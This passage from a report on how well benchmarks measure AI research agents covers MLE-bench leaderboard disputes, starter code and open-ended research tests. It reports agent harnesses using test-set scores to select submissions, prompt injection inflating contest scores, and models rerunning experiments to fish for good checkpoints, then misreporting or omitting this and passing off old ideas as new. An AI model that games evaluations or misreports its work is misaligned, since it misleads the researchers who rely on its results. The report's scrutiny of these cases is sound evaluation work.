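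The maintainers then moved both entries to a separate table. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, which strongly favours the Chinese company Baidu, dates the move to 23 March. It reports that Disarray received yes-or-no feedback from the test set, and cites the agent's error of 0.0 on a satellite-positioning task as a sign of cheating. That score is weak evidence of feedback, because the faulty log files in the smartphone competition would allow the same result.

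Later that month, a participant published an audit of every entry for which code or papers were available. It makes two main charges. One is against Famou-Agent, Baidu's system, which had three entries on the main leaderboard, including the top one at 64.4 percent. According to the audit, the only MLE-bench scoring code in Baidu's public repository graded each program on the test set and gave it the value

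1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) + *b*,

where *s* is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and *b* is 1 for bronze, 2 for silver, 3 for gold and 0 otherwise. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a program with a medal would always outrank one without. If bronze required a score of 0.83, a program at 0.82 would be worth 0.69 and one at 0.83 would be worth 1.70. An agent that used this value to choose which programs to develop would have known exactly when it had crossed a medal threshold.

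Famou-Agent's developers deny this. They said that the agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set", and the Machine Heart article says that the agent reached 64.4 percent without private feedback. The participant replies that Baidu emptied the repository on 15 March and has published no code that supports the denial. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute without logs from the submitted runs. The scoring code is strong evidence about the published version of the agent, but BenMyoung noted that the repository contained the first version, not the one behind the top entry.

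The other accusation concerns KAPSO, an agent from the company Leeroo with a medal rate of 50.7 percent. The participant found that KAPSO's harness graded every valid submission on the test set and stopped the run once one had earned a medal. In this case the developers had described the practice in their paper, yet KAPSO stayed on the main leaderboard while LoongFlow and Disarray did not.

The audit's most useful finding may be how little anyone could check. Of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard, 15 came with a complete implementation, eight with partial material, and five with neither code nor a technical report. The maintainers had in effect assumed that entries without code followed the rules, but moved the two whose developers had disclosed using test feedback. The participant argued that this rewards secrecy, and proposed a single leaderboard with columns for hardware, outside knowledge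 and test feedback. LoongFlow's critic had instead wanted a separate track for any agent that uses test scores. The separate track makes more sense for a number that people will read as a medal rate, but neither arrangement works if the maintainers rely on developers to report themselves.

If the charges are true, they affect the leaderboard's order more than the general level of performance. MLEvolve won medals in 61.3 percent of competitions, and the participant found no test feedback in its published code. The claim that agents passed 60 percent in early 2026 therefore doesn't depend on Famou-Agent, although MLEvolve draws on a prepared knowledge base.

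The maintainers stopped accepting new entries on 24 April 2026. warlockee (2026) submitted *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* anyway in May to put it on record. It includes a declaration that the harness gives the agent no information from the test set during a run. That wording would still allow a developer to save many programs and pick the best by test score after the run, although warlockee says Orze's submissions were chosen by cross-validation.

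Orze's headline figure also shows why someone other than the developer should count the medals. The 20 medals in 22 competitions include a gold in Spaceship Titanic, which isn't in MLE-bench Lite. It replaced a Lite competition on New York taxi fares, for which Orze's grader returned no medal. warlockee blames a fault in that grader. Orze won medals in 19 of the 22 competitions on the official list, or 86.4 percent.

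The leaderboard was still closed to new entries in October 2026, when Jin and colleagues said the pause was meant to keep results fair and comparable. BenMyoung was waiting for new submission criteria before updating CobraAgent's entry. In the meantime, developers publish results from their own runs, and readers have to check them themselves.

### When outside knowledge is fair

Developers of search-based agents can reasonably reply to some of this criticism that engineers look things up all the time, and no one would fault them for reading the winning solution to a problem they are working on. A company that wants a good model has no reason to care whether the agent remembered the method, found it online or invented it.

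The reply is right about claims of usefulness. If a system with web access produces a medal-winning program for a task whose solution is public, it has done something many people would pay for. *AgentGA* (2026), a paper on an agent that evolves programs for Kaggle tasks, interprets its scores this way, as a measure of how well the system performs with whatever public knowledge its backbone model has, not how well it would solve each task from scratch.

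Comparisons between two harnesses also remain valid if both use the same backbone model and the same sources, because both can then draw on the same knowledge. One harness may still be better at getting the model to recall old solutions, an advantage that would disappear on a new problem.

The comparison with human entrants is less valid, because the people on the leaderboard competed before the winning write-up existed. An agent that reads the write-up and then outscores 95 percent of them has done a different task, closer to reproducing a known result than to winning a contest.

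Leaked answers most weaken claims about how an agent performs on new problems. Suppose an agent wins a medal on every task for which it has the solution, and these tasks make up a share *q* of the benchmark. If its medal rate on the rest is *m*, its measured rate is *m*(1 − *q*) + *q*. With a measured rate of 60 percent, *m* could be 60 percent if there are no such tasks, or about 47 percent if they make up a quarter of the benchmark, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Evidence that knowledge transfers therefore requires experiments that withhold the target task's solution from the agent, such as the held-out test by Jin and colleagues.

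None of this justifies using test labels or test scores. A hospital that trains a model on last year's scans does not have next year's diagnoses, so an agent that needed those diagnoses to choose its program would be useless there.

### Live competitions

Entering an agent in a competition that is still running avoids most of these problems. No winning solution exists yet for it to remember or retrieve. The organisers keep the test labels on their own computers, so a developer cannot connect the final grader to the agent. Human rivals work at the same time, with the same tools and public posts, so comparing the agent with them is much fairer than comparing it with a leaderboard from 2013. CoMind's results in eight open competitions are valuable for these reasons, even though the rankings were not final.

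Live contests are still vulnerable because entrants usually see scores on part of the hidden data during the contest and can tune their programs to them. One competition on the contest site AIcrowd has an unusually thorough safeguard. As the organisers explain in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, each team chooses up to two of its programs at the end of a phase, and the organisers run them again on newly generated test cases. This is practical because the test cases are small neural networks with random weights, which a computer can produce without limit, whereas organisers of a contest on medical scans would need scans from new patients.

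Entrants can also attack the scoring. In another AIcrowd contest, a participant saw an accuracy of 1.00 on the public leaderboard and asked whether the data had leaked. The organisers replied in *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?* that the high scores came from prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a language model has to process. They were considering new rules and technical defences. A live contest therefore still needs someone to examine perfect scores, as MLE-bench does.

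The greater difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Only a few suitable contests run at any time, each can last for months, and nobody can repeat one 20 times to average out luck. If an agent's true medal rate is 50 percent, its measured rate over eight contests has a standard error of 18 percentage points. To detect a difference of 10 points between two agents entered in separate contests, researchers would need about 200 contests for each agent. Entering both agents in the same contests would reduce that number, but it would probably still be more than a research group could manage in a year.

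Recently finished competitions are a compromise. Researchers can run an agent on them as often as they like, but must choose ones that ended after the backbone model's training cutoff, a date that moves forward with every new model. If the agent has web access, they must also limit it to pages from before the contest's deadline, since winners often publish their solutions within days. Chan and colleagues suggested regularly adding new competitions to MLE-bench, and *MLRC-Bench*, a set of seven research competitions, is designed to keep growing in this way.

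## What a competition and its starter code decide for the agent

Even a Kaggle competition with no leaks would test only part of a researcher's job, because the organisers have already chosen the problem, collected the data and picked the metric. Some benchmarks leave the agent even less to do by providing *starter code*, which is working code such as a data loader, a baseline program or an evaluation script.

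### Eight decisions in a research project

A machine-learning project requires at least eight decisions. The table shows which of them an agent still has to make in MLE-bench, and what changes when a task also comes with starter code.

| Decision | In an MLE-bench competition | With starter code |
|---|---|---|
| Question | organisers set it | no change |
| Data | organisers supply them; the agent chooses its own validation split | code loads the data, often with a fixed split |
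| Measure of success | organisers choose the metric; the agent writes code to compute it | a script computes it |
| Baseline | only a sample submission | a working program to beat |
| Code base | the agent writes it | the agent edits an existing one |
| Experiments | the agent chooses them | the agent chooses them, sometimes within set limits |
| Stopping point | a 24-hour limit, though the agent may stop sooner | no change |
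| Conclusion | a file of predictions | no change |

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the competitions they picked have clear problem statements, clean data and clear metrics, whereas real AI research "may not even have a clear problem statement".

The remaining decisions can still be hard. In the Reddit competition, the agent had to realise that a random validation split would be too easy, and in the energy forecast, it had to work out which readings would arrive in time.

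After a set of experiments, a researcher must decide whether the new method is better in general or only on the dataset tested, but an MLE-bench agent never has to explain why its predictions are good or where else its method would work.

### What five benchmarks supply

MLE-bench has no starter code, so agents write everything from scratch. Chan and colleagues contrast it with an older benchmark, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), which has 13 tasks, each starting from a simple working program. Three later benchmarks also start from existing code. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) has 13 tasks that range from image classification to game theory. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has 18 research problems in areas such as privacy and fairness. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks like those MLExpert attempted, and in each the agent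 tries to improve one component.

| Benchmark | Code at the start | What the agent may edit | Feedback from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | none | everything it writes | whether the submission file is valid |
| MLAgentBench | a simple baseline | files in its workspace | output of the experiments it runs |
| MLGym | usually a baseline | everything except the data and the evaluation script | the test score, as often as it asks |
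| FML-bench | a research code base | a list of files | a validation score after each of 100 steps |
| MLS-Bench | a research code base and at least three strong methods | marked parts of the code | scores from up to three test runs |

A score means something different on each benchmark. MLAgentBench counts a run as a success if it improves on the baseline by at least 10 percent, so the result depends on how good the baseline is. If the starter program guesses among ten equally common classes, it is right 10 percent of the time, and an agent succeeds by reaching 11 percent. If the program is already right 92 percent of the time, no agent can succeed, because a 10 percent improvement would put accuracy above 100 percent. The best agent in the original tests used Claude 3 Opus and had an average success rate of 37.5 percent. Success rates ranged from 100 percent on well-known older datasets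 to zero on recent Kaggle challenges, some of which may have appeared after the model was trained.

In MLGym, an agent can ask for its test score at any time, which would count as leaked feedback in MLE-bench. Nathani and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 usually beat the baselines by finding better settings, without proposing new algorithms.

Zou and colleagues leave the least work to the agent. In FML-bench, the agent decides what to try next and writes an instruction, which a shared code editor turns into code with one call to a language model. The benchmark then runs the program, and after 100 steps it submits the version with the best validation score. This design is meant to ensure that any difference between two agents' results comes from how they choose experiments.

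In MLS-Bench, the agent may edit only the component under study. Lyu and colleagues make the editable part just large enough to fit every strong published method, then check that each method still reaches its published performance when confined to that part. Shared settings, such as the number of training passes, stay within fixed limits, and a cap on model size stops the agent from winning with a bigger network. Removing the cap did not consistently raise average scores, but some agents then beat the best human method by enlarging the model.

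MLS-Bench also takes over part of the conclusion. Every task has at least three evaluation settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the task score is the geometric mean

*S* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₖ)^(1/*k*),

where *s*ᵢ is the score in setting *i*. A method that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.33, although its ordinary average is 0.43. The agent cannot make up for failure in one setting by doing very well in another, and it doesn't have to decide for itself what would count as evidence that its method generalises.

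### House prices with three levels of help

MLGym includes a Kaggle task on predicting house prices. The task's baseline is ridge regression, a simple linear model, and one of its metrics is root mean squared error, which penalises large errors heavily. Suppose we gave an agent this task with less and less help.

| What the agent receives | Mistakes that become possible |
|---|---|
| Data, metric, the ridge program, a scoring script and test scores on request | tuning the ridge model when another kind would do better; choosing a program that suits only these test houses; keeping a fault in the starter code |
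| Data and metric only | misreading a column; computing the metric wrongly; a validation split that lets in information from the answers; an unusable submission file |
| A property company's request for better valuations | answering the wrong question; collecting the wrong data; choosing a bad metric; stopping at the wrong time; claiming too much |

Without starter code, the agent has to interpret the raw data. A blank in the garage column may mean that a house has no garage, in which case filling it with the average garage size would be a mistake. The agent also has to produce a file that the grader can read, which used to be a serious obstacle. Running in AIDE, GPT-4o made a valid submission in only 54.9 percent of its MLE-bench attempts, and o1-preview in 82.8 percent. A starter program that writes a correct file would prevent many of these failures.

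The property company's request doesn't specify a metric either. Suppose one program's estimates are off by $20,000 on a $100,000 house and $50,000 on a $1,000,000 house, while a second program's are off by $5,000 and $80,000. The first program has the lower root mean squared error, about $38,000 compared with $57,000, because it is closer on the expensive house. But its average error as a share of the price is higher, at 12.5 percent compared with 6.5 percent. Which program is better depends on whether the company cares about total dollars or about treating all its customers equally well.

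The agent could also train on asking prices when the company needs sale prices, or test only on city flats and then recommend the model for farmhouses. Mistakes like these are hard to catch because they don't show up in any score. An agent can get an excellent test score for predicting the wrong target, whereas misreading the garage column will usually lower its score.

### How much starter code matters

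No one appears to have published an experiment that gives the same agent the same task with and without starter code. Nathani and colleagues suggest creating an easier version of a task with baseline code and a harder one with no code or buggy code, but they don't report a comparison of the two.

Comparing results across benchmarks is a poor substitute for testing agents on matching tasks with and without starter code. The MLAB harness from MLAgentBench won almost no medals in MLE-bench, despite the 37.5 percent success rate above. But the two results come from different backbone models and tasks, and a medal is a much harder target than a 10 percent improvement. *AIRS-Bench* (2026) has 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers, all without baseline code, but no matching set that includes it.

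Some experiments come close to measuring how much starting code helps an agent. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that revise a program for training a language model. In one test, the agents lost all record of earlier trials but kept the current best code, because such a process "must give the agent something to edit". The test therefore measures the value of the record, but not the value of the code.

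The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment in which Brilliantov and colleagues added a shared baseline. Choices among programs improved, but the best program was worse. This suggests that starter code can prevent errors but also narrow what an agent tries. But this is only one experiment, and the fixed validation split alone may explain the better choices.

Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code base. The agents did no better, and often did worse because they changed code unrelated to the method. Limits on editing can therefore raise a score by preventing such changes, but on an ordinary project no one would have marked which lines are safe to change.

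Starter code can also give away part of the answer. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built tasks from five 2025 papers by removing each paper's new method from its code. They put the method back to check that the paper's results still held, then had people check that the version for agents ran and contained no hints about the method. Without this second check, an agent could learn what to build from a leftover function name or an unused setting.

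The effect of starter code would not be hard to test directly. *harbor-datasets-mlab* repackages nine MLAgentBench tasks, including house prices, and lists data, instructions and a scoring program for each, but does not mention starter code. Researchers could run the same agent on the original and repackaged tasks with the same hardware and scoring. A third version with only the data loader and scoring script would show whether starter code helps by preventing mechanical errors or by giving the agent a program to improve.

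### Do competition scores overstate research ability?

The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Open-ended research requires decisions that a competition makes in advance.
2. An agent that makes the remaining decisions well may make those badly.
3. People who see a high score take it as evidence of research ability in general.

The table of eight decisions supports the premise that a competition makes some of the agent's decisions for it, and Chan and colleagues accept that this is true of their own benchmark. How much this matters depends on the work. A retailer that forecasts next week's sales already has its data and its measure of success, so a Kaggle-style test covers most of what its agent would do. The test covers less of the work for a laboratory that wants to know why its models fail, because the laboratory starts with neither.

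Lyu and colleagues have some of the best evidence on whether skill at the tested part carries over. On five tasks about training language models, agents normally had three full-size runs, each with a model of 345 million parameters. In a freer version, the agents could use the computation of the first two runs however they liked. Computation was measured as *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. A model with 51 million parameters uses about 15 percent as much computation as the full-size one on the same text, so an agent could replace the first two runs with 13 small ones.

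Performance generally fell, and only one of the five models, GPT-5.4, improved. It used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. An agent could have used the freer budget for two full-size runs, almost exactly as before, so the drop likely came from how the agents chose to use it. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgement to plan experiments and interpret them. With only five tasks, chance may account for some of the drop. The models also date from spring 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

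Even the ranking of agents can change when the test changes. In the experiments by Toledo and colleagues, AIRA's tree search won more medals than AIDE. In FML-bench, where all agents ran on GPT-5.4 and used the same code editor, AIRA came last of six and AIDE was in the middle. The AI Scientist v2, which uses an elaborate tree search, came first with an average improvement of 0.193, but a simple greedy agent called Autoresearch reached 0.192. (An improvement of 0.19 is like raising accuracy by 19 percentage points.)

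A medal rate is still informative, because skills can go together without one guaranteeing the other. MLExpert's training improved its results both on Kaggle and on most of the MLS-Bench tasks that its developers tried. The evidence supports the premise, which is only that an agent may be bad at the other decisions.

Chan and colleagues wrote that a model that solves much of MLE-bench "likely possesses the capability to execute many open-ended ML tasks". Agents now win medals in well over half of the competitions, so by that standard they should already have this capability. The prediction may be right, but MLE-bench can't confirm it because its tasks are not open-ended in this sense.

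Nathani and colleagues call their tasks open-ended, but they place MLGym at level 1 on their proposed scale of research ability, which runs from 0 to 5. Level 1 means improving on a baseline that is not the best known. Identifying important research questions appears only at level 4.

A medal rate can therefore be an accurate measure of how often an agent wins medals but weak evidence that the agent could run a research project. This argument doesn't show that agents are bad at the decisions already made for them, or how misleading a score is. That requires tests in which agents have to make those decisions (see the next section).

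### Novelty in ten Kaggle competitions

Research usually aims at something new, whereas a competition rewards a good score even if the method is familiar. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined whether novelty and good scores go together. It used ten MLE-bench competitions, chosen because they had many public notebooks (877 to 3,747 each), to compare the agents' methods with what people had tried.

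They ran AIDE with GPT-5 and with the open model Qwen3-32B, and AIRA-dojo with Qwen3-32B. Each run lasted up to eight hours and produced at most ten *episodes*, where an episode starts with a new plan and ends with a valid score. Bhushan and colleagues rated the novelty of each episode from 0 to 4 in two ways, using terms from the philosopher Margaret Boden:

- *P-creativity* (psychological) is how much an episode differs from the agent's own earlier episodes in the same run.
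- *H-creativity* (historical) is how much it differs from the public human notebooks for that competition.

GPT-5 rated each episode's P-creativity by comparing it with all the earlier episodes. To rate H-creativity, it compared the episode with the most similar human notebooks, which a program had selected. Three people also rated the P-creativity of 300 episodes, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with GPT-5's.

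The study measures usefulness separately as

Impact = (*S* − *S*_sample) / (*S*_top − *S*_sample),

where *S* is the episode's score, *S*_sample is the score of the sample submission and *S*_top is the best human score. If the sample submission scores 0.50 and the best human 0.90, an episode that scores 0.80 has an impact of 0.75.

As the runs went on, impact rose and P-creativity fell. The agents tried different approaches early and then refined one of them. Human competitors did the same, though more slowly. But from one episode to the next, changes in novelty had almost no correlation with changes in impact (between −0.03 and 0.06 for the agents), so trying something different did not reliably raise or lower impact.

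AIDE with GPT-5 averaged 1.42 on H-creativity, almost twice the 0.74 of human notebooks that reached gold-medal level, but only 21 percent of its runs earned a medal. Among medal-winning human notebooks, novelty rose with medal level, averaging 0.29 for bronze, 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold.

| Source of the programs | Average H-creativity |
|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| AIDE with Qwen3-32B | 0.84 |
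| AIRA-dojo with Qwen3-32B | 0.80 |
| Gold-level human notebooks | 0.74 |
| Agents' programs for a different competition | 2.39 |

The last row shows a test of whether a program can be rated novel just for being irrelevant. Bhushan and colleagues took programs that agents had written for one competition and rated them against the human notebooks from another competition with a different type of data. The mismatched programs scored 2.39, well above the agents' programs for the right competition, so the agents had not strayed entirely from the task. But the result also confirms that a useless program can get a very high novelty rating.

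The comparison with medal winners is not entirely fair because the human notebooks in that group were written after the competitions ended, when their writers could read the winning solutions. Notebooks that build on published solutions will resemble the public notebooks, so their low novelty ratings are weak evidence of how original the winners were during the contest. The finding that GPT-5 was "more novel" than gold medallists therefore mainly shows that its programs were less like the public ones.

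In one run on diseased cassava leaves, AIDE with GPT-5 began with a conventional image classifier and reached the maximum score for novelty (an H-creativity of 4) in its fourth episode. It then kept refining that approach, but its accuracy stayed the same for six episodes in a row. Agents had no good way to tell an unfinished idea from a poor one. After 92 episodes with high novelty and low impact, they refined the same approach 87 percent of the time, with a median gain of zero.

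*MLRC-Bench* reports a similar mismatch on research competitions, where the ideas a language model judged novel were not the ones that worked best. Giving agents ideas from people or another AI did not consistently raise their scores either. Coming up with ideas is therefore only one obstacle, and skill at building and testing programs, which Kaggle does measure, remains important.

The study by Bhushan and colleagues supports the claim that a competition score is a poor measure of originality, but it provides less evidence about originality in open-ended research. Impact and H-creativity depend on a fixed metric and a large set of earlier attempts at the same problem. Kaggle provides these, but Bhushan and colleagues note that open-ended research usually has neither.

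### What fixed tasks do well

One argument for fixed tasks is that they make failures easier to diagnose. If an agent picks its own question, data and metric and the project fails, researchers may not know which choice caused the failure. Researchers can use FML-bench to compare ways of choosing experiments because nothing else varies. In MLS-Bench, the cap on model size lets them tell a better method from a bigger model.

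Fixed tasks also let researchers compare agents with people, using the leaderboard on Kaggle and published methods in MLS-Bench. On the MLS-Bench scale, the best human methods average 42.6, and the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 on its final submission. The agent could read the full code of those methods, so the comparison is evidence specifically about its ability to improve on existing work it can see.

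A fixed task can also make an agent look worse than it is. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that missing libraries or conflicting software versions can cause failures unrelated to research ability. The model in FML-bench's code editor cannot run the code and fix it within the same edit, although Brilliantov and colleagues found that strong models gain much from doing this. In MLS-Bench's main experiment, the agent gets only three test runs, far fewer than a researcher would expect.

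More time or hardware raises an agent's score only if the agent knows how to use it. In MLE-bench, GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7 to 11.8 percent when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24. It did about equally well with no graphics processor, one or two, and Chan and colleagues found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second one.

More time might help people even more. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 problems, including some from MLS-Bench. They compared the agents' progress with the simplest use of a large budget, which is to start afresh many times and keep the best result. The best of *n* independent attempts beats the best of *m* others with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). On the Elo scale used in chess, this is a lead of

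400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

points, so ten times as many attempts are worth 400 points. Agents in one long session often improved faster than this at first, but eventually more slowly, at which point starting again would have been a better use of the tokens.

In a programming contest that both people and agents attempted, the agents levelled off within their runs of up to three days, while the ten best humans kept improving and overtook them. The contest involved no machine learning and its top ten are exceptional people, but it suggests that a 24-hour limit can understate what an agent would achieve with more time. The limit can also make agents look better against people given the same 24 hours than they would in a longer contest. MLE-bench compares agents that had a day with people who often had months, so its medal rates don't favour agents in this way.

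## Results on work closer to open-ended research

In several tests, the agent makes some of the decisions that Kaggle would otherwise make for it. In most of these, it has to beat a published result or invent a method. In the most open one, it gets a research question and has to write a paper. Agents have usually done worse on these tests than on MLE-bench. They have done best on problems where they could check their progress by running a program.

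### Papers with the method removed

*MLRC-Bench*, released in 2025, is the closest of these tests to Kaggle. Its seven problems come from research competitions, so the data and metric are fixed, but the agent is supposed to devise a new method. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that the agent closes:

*G* = (*s*_agent − *s*_baseline) / (*s*_human − *s*_baseline).

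The best agent closed 9.3 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best human. If the baseline scored 60 and the best human 80, the agent would score 61.9. Garikaparthi and colleagues list a budget of five hours and about $2 for these tasks in their comparison of benchmarks. The 9.3 percent result comes from models of early 2025, which several newer generations have replaced, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

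ResearchGym removes the new method from five 2025 papers and asks the agent to find its own. Garikaparthi and colleagues used GPT-5 to narrow 1,387 papers singled out by leading AI conferences to 90, then picked five by hand. The five papers cover reinforcement learning, learning new classes without forgetting old ones, matching images to text, splitting materials-science text into tokens, and explaining predictions about time series. The agent gets starter code, the datasets, working baselines and a scoring script it can run at any time. It has one GPU for 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 to spend on its backbone model.

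An agent running on GPT-5 tried each problem three times. It beat the supplied baselines in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5 percent. That run, on the problem of explaining time-series predictions, also beat the published method. On average, the agent finished only 26.5 percent of the 39 smaller tests that make up the problems. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.2 also succeeded occasionally but failed often.

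With only one success in 15 runs, luck could have played a large part. Even if the runs were independent, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 32 percent. Still, the result shows that an agent of that generation could sometimes beat a method that conference reviewers had singled out.

ResearchGym also reports the agent's score divided by the published method's score, which can overstate the agent's progress. If the baseline scores 80 and the published method scores 85, an agent that returns the baseline unchanged gets 0.94 despite making no improvement.

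### Published results as the target

AIRS-Bench supplies no baseline code for its 20 tasks, so the agent has to build everything from the data and the task description. AIRA2, the Meta agent with eight parallel workers, beat the best published result on 6 of the 20. That is a much higher rate than in ResearchGym, but ResearchGym requires the agent to find a substitute for one missing idea, while AIRS-Bench accepts any method that raises the score. An agent might beat an older AIRS-Bench result just by starting from a pretrained network that wasn't available at the time. MLS-Bench caps model size so that agents can't improve their scores simply by using a larger model.

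NatureBench sets a similar target in science. MLExpert surpassed five of ten papers, and the single-session agent Malena surpassed about a fifth to a quarter of 40. These figures aren't comparable because MLExpert had half as much time as Malena and had trained on problems of the same type.

Brilliantov and colleagues also scored each NatureBench run by its best submission on the hidden test, so the selection gap doesn't lower the agent's score. Malena reached 26.7 percent with Kimi K3, with a 95 percent interval from 20.0 to 32.5. The figure would probably be lower if the agent had to choose its own final answer.

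NatureBench and AIRS-Bench, like MLE-bench, don't require the agent to explain why its program did better or whether it would also do better on other data.

### Reinventing a training method

In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI examined whether models could rediscover a technique that people had already found but the models had not encountered. The technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results.

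GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a strong existing training method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but had no internet access. Epoch AI set the goal and the metrics. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, interpret the experiments and decide when to stop. Each model's score was its gain over the existing method as a share of SDPO's gain, the same kind of measure as in MLRC-Bench.

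On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the gain. But its method made training much slower, and a slower method may be no better than running the old one for longer. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the improvement, Sol's share fell to 15 percent. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's share was 2 percent (full report, Owen 2026), which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

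Both models had reported better results than these. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the ones that scored well. The best of several such runs will look like an improvement even if the method does nothing. The models knew this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new. Someone using these models for research would therefore have to read their logs as well as their conclusions, which would reduce the time saved.

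While Epoch AI was finishing the study, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both models showed signs of having memorized its details. Epoch AI could therefore still test whether they could make the method work, but not whether they could invent it.

Astra scored highest of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never credited the method, although it had searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. Epoch AI also ran Fable 5 with the text of the paper provided. None of these attempts scored as well as the original SDPO.

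This result is relevant to search-based agents because finding the right paper is the most that retrieval could do for an agent on this task, and it wasn't enough. The agent still had to persist through early experiments, when a good method looks bad because it isn't yet properly implemented.

The bar was also high because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many human researchers trying to improve on the same baseline would presumably have failed. The 15 percent score therefore compares Sol with people who made a discovery, rather than with a typical researcher given the same 3,000 hours.

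### Two unpublished research questions

In all the tests so far, someone has already decided how to measure success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left that to the agent. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, then had some of the paper's authors review what the agent wrote. Because the paper's findings weren't online, the agent couldn't look them up or recall them from training.

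They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on, their structure and how far people can control them. The other was about TabPFN, a model trained in advance to make predictions from new tables of data. Such a model can go wrong when the new data differ systematically from the data it relies on, so the task was to design a detector for such differences.

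The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 for the backbone model, separate credits for GPUs, its own computer and full web access. It could start subagents, ask one to review the draft, and send the draft to three outside AI reviewing tools.

People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. They extended the deadline after the agents had submitted papers but rated their own work below the acceptance standard.

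The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. In the TabPFN run, four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about errors expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but neither agent did.

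The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and saw that these resembled their own early ideas. The personas agent produced a minor finding that interested them. Training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

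Each agent first tested its most ambitious hypothesis on a small dataset that was artificial or chosen by hand, and dropped the hypothesis when the result was negative. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

The personas agent planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods. It saw some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work. A few failed attempts are weak evidence for that claim, and Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the argument a "'proof by example' fallacy".

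AI reviews had warned the agents about many of these problems. The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, mostly narrowing its claims and adding caveats. The final self-review of the personas paper noted that the agent had picked traits that were easy to tell apart, which was also one of the human reviewer's main objections. But the AI reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

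The agents used less than half of their model budgets. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about deadlines from human writing.

Over several days, the agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them. The personas paper had no figures in its main text and cited 16 works, while the original had 15 figures and cited 52 works.

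Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It found a real dataset with shifted data, a clear improvement on the artificial shifts that Opus had relied on. But it made the opposite budgeting mistake from Opus. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It also failed to produce a new method.

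The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or were locked into an early conclusion. The Epoch AI study supports the last two explanations more than the first, at least as a partial account. Fable 5.1 had the creative idea but abandoned it after a few bad experiments, much as the Opus agents abandoned theirs.

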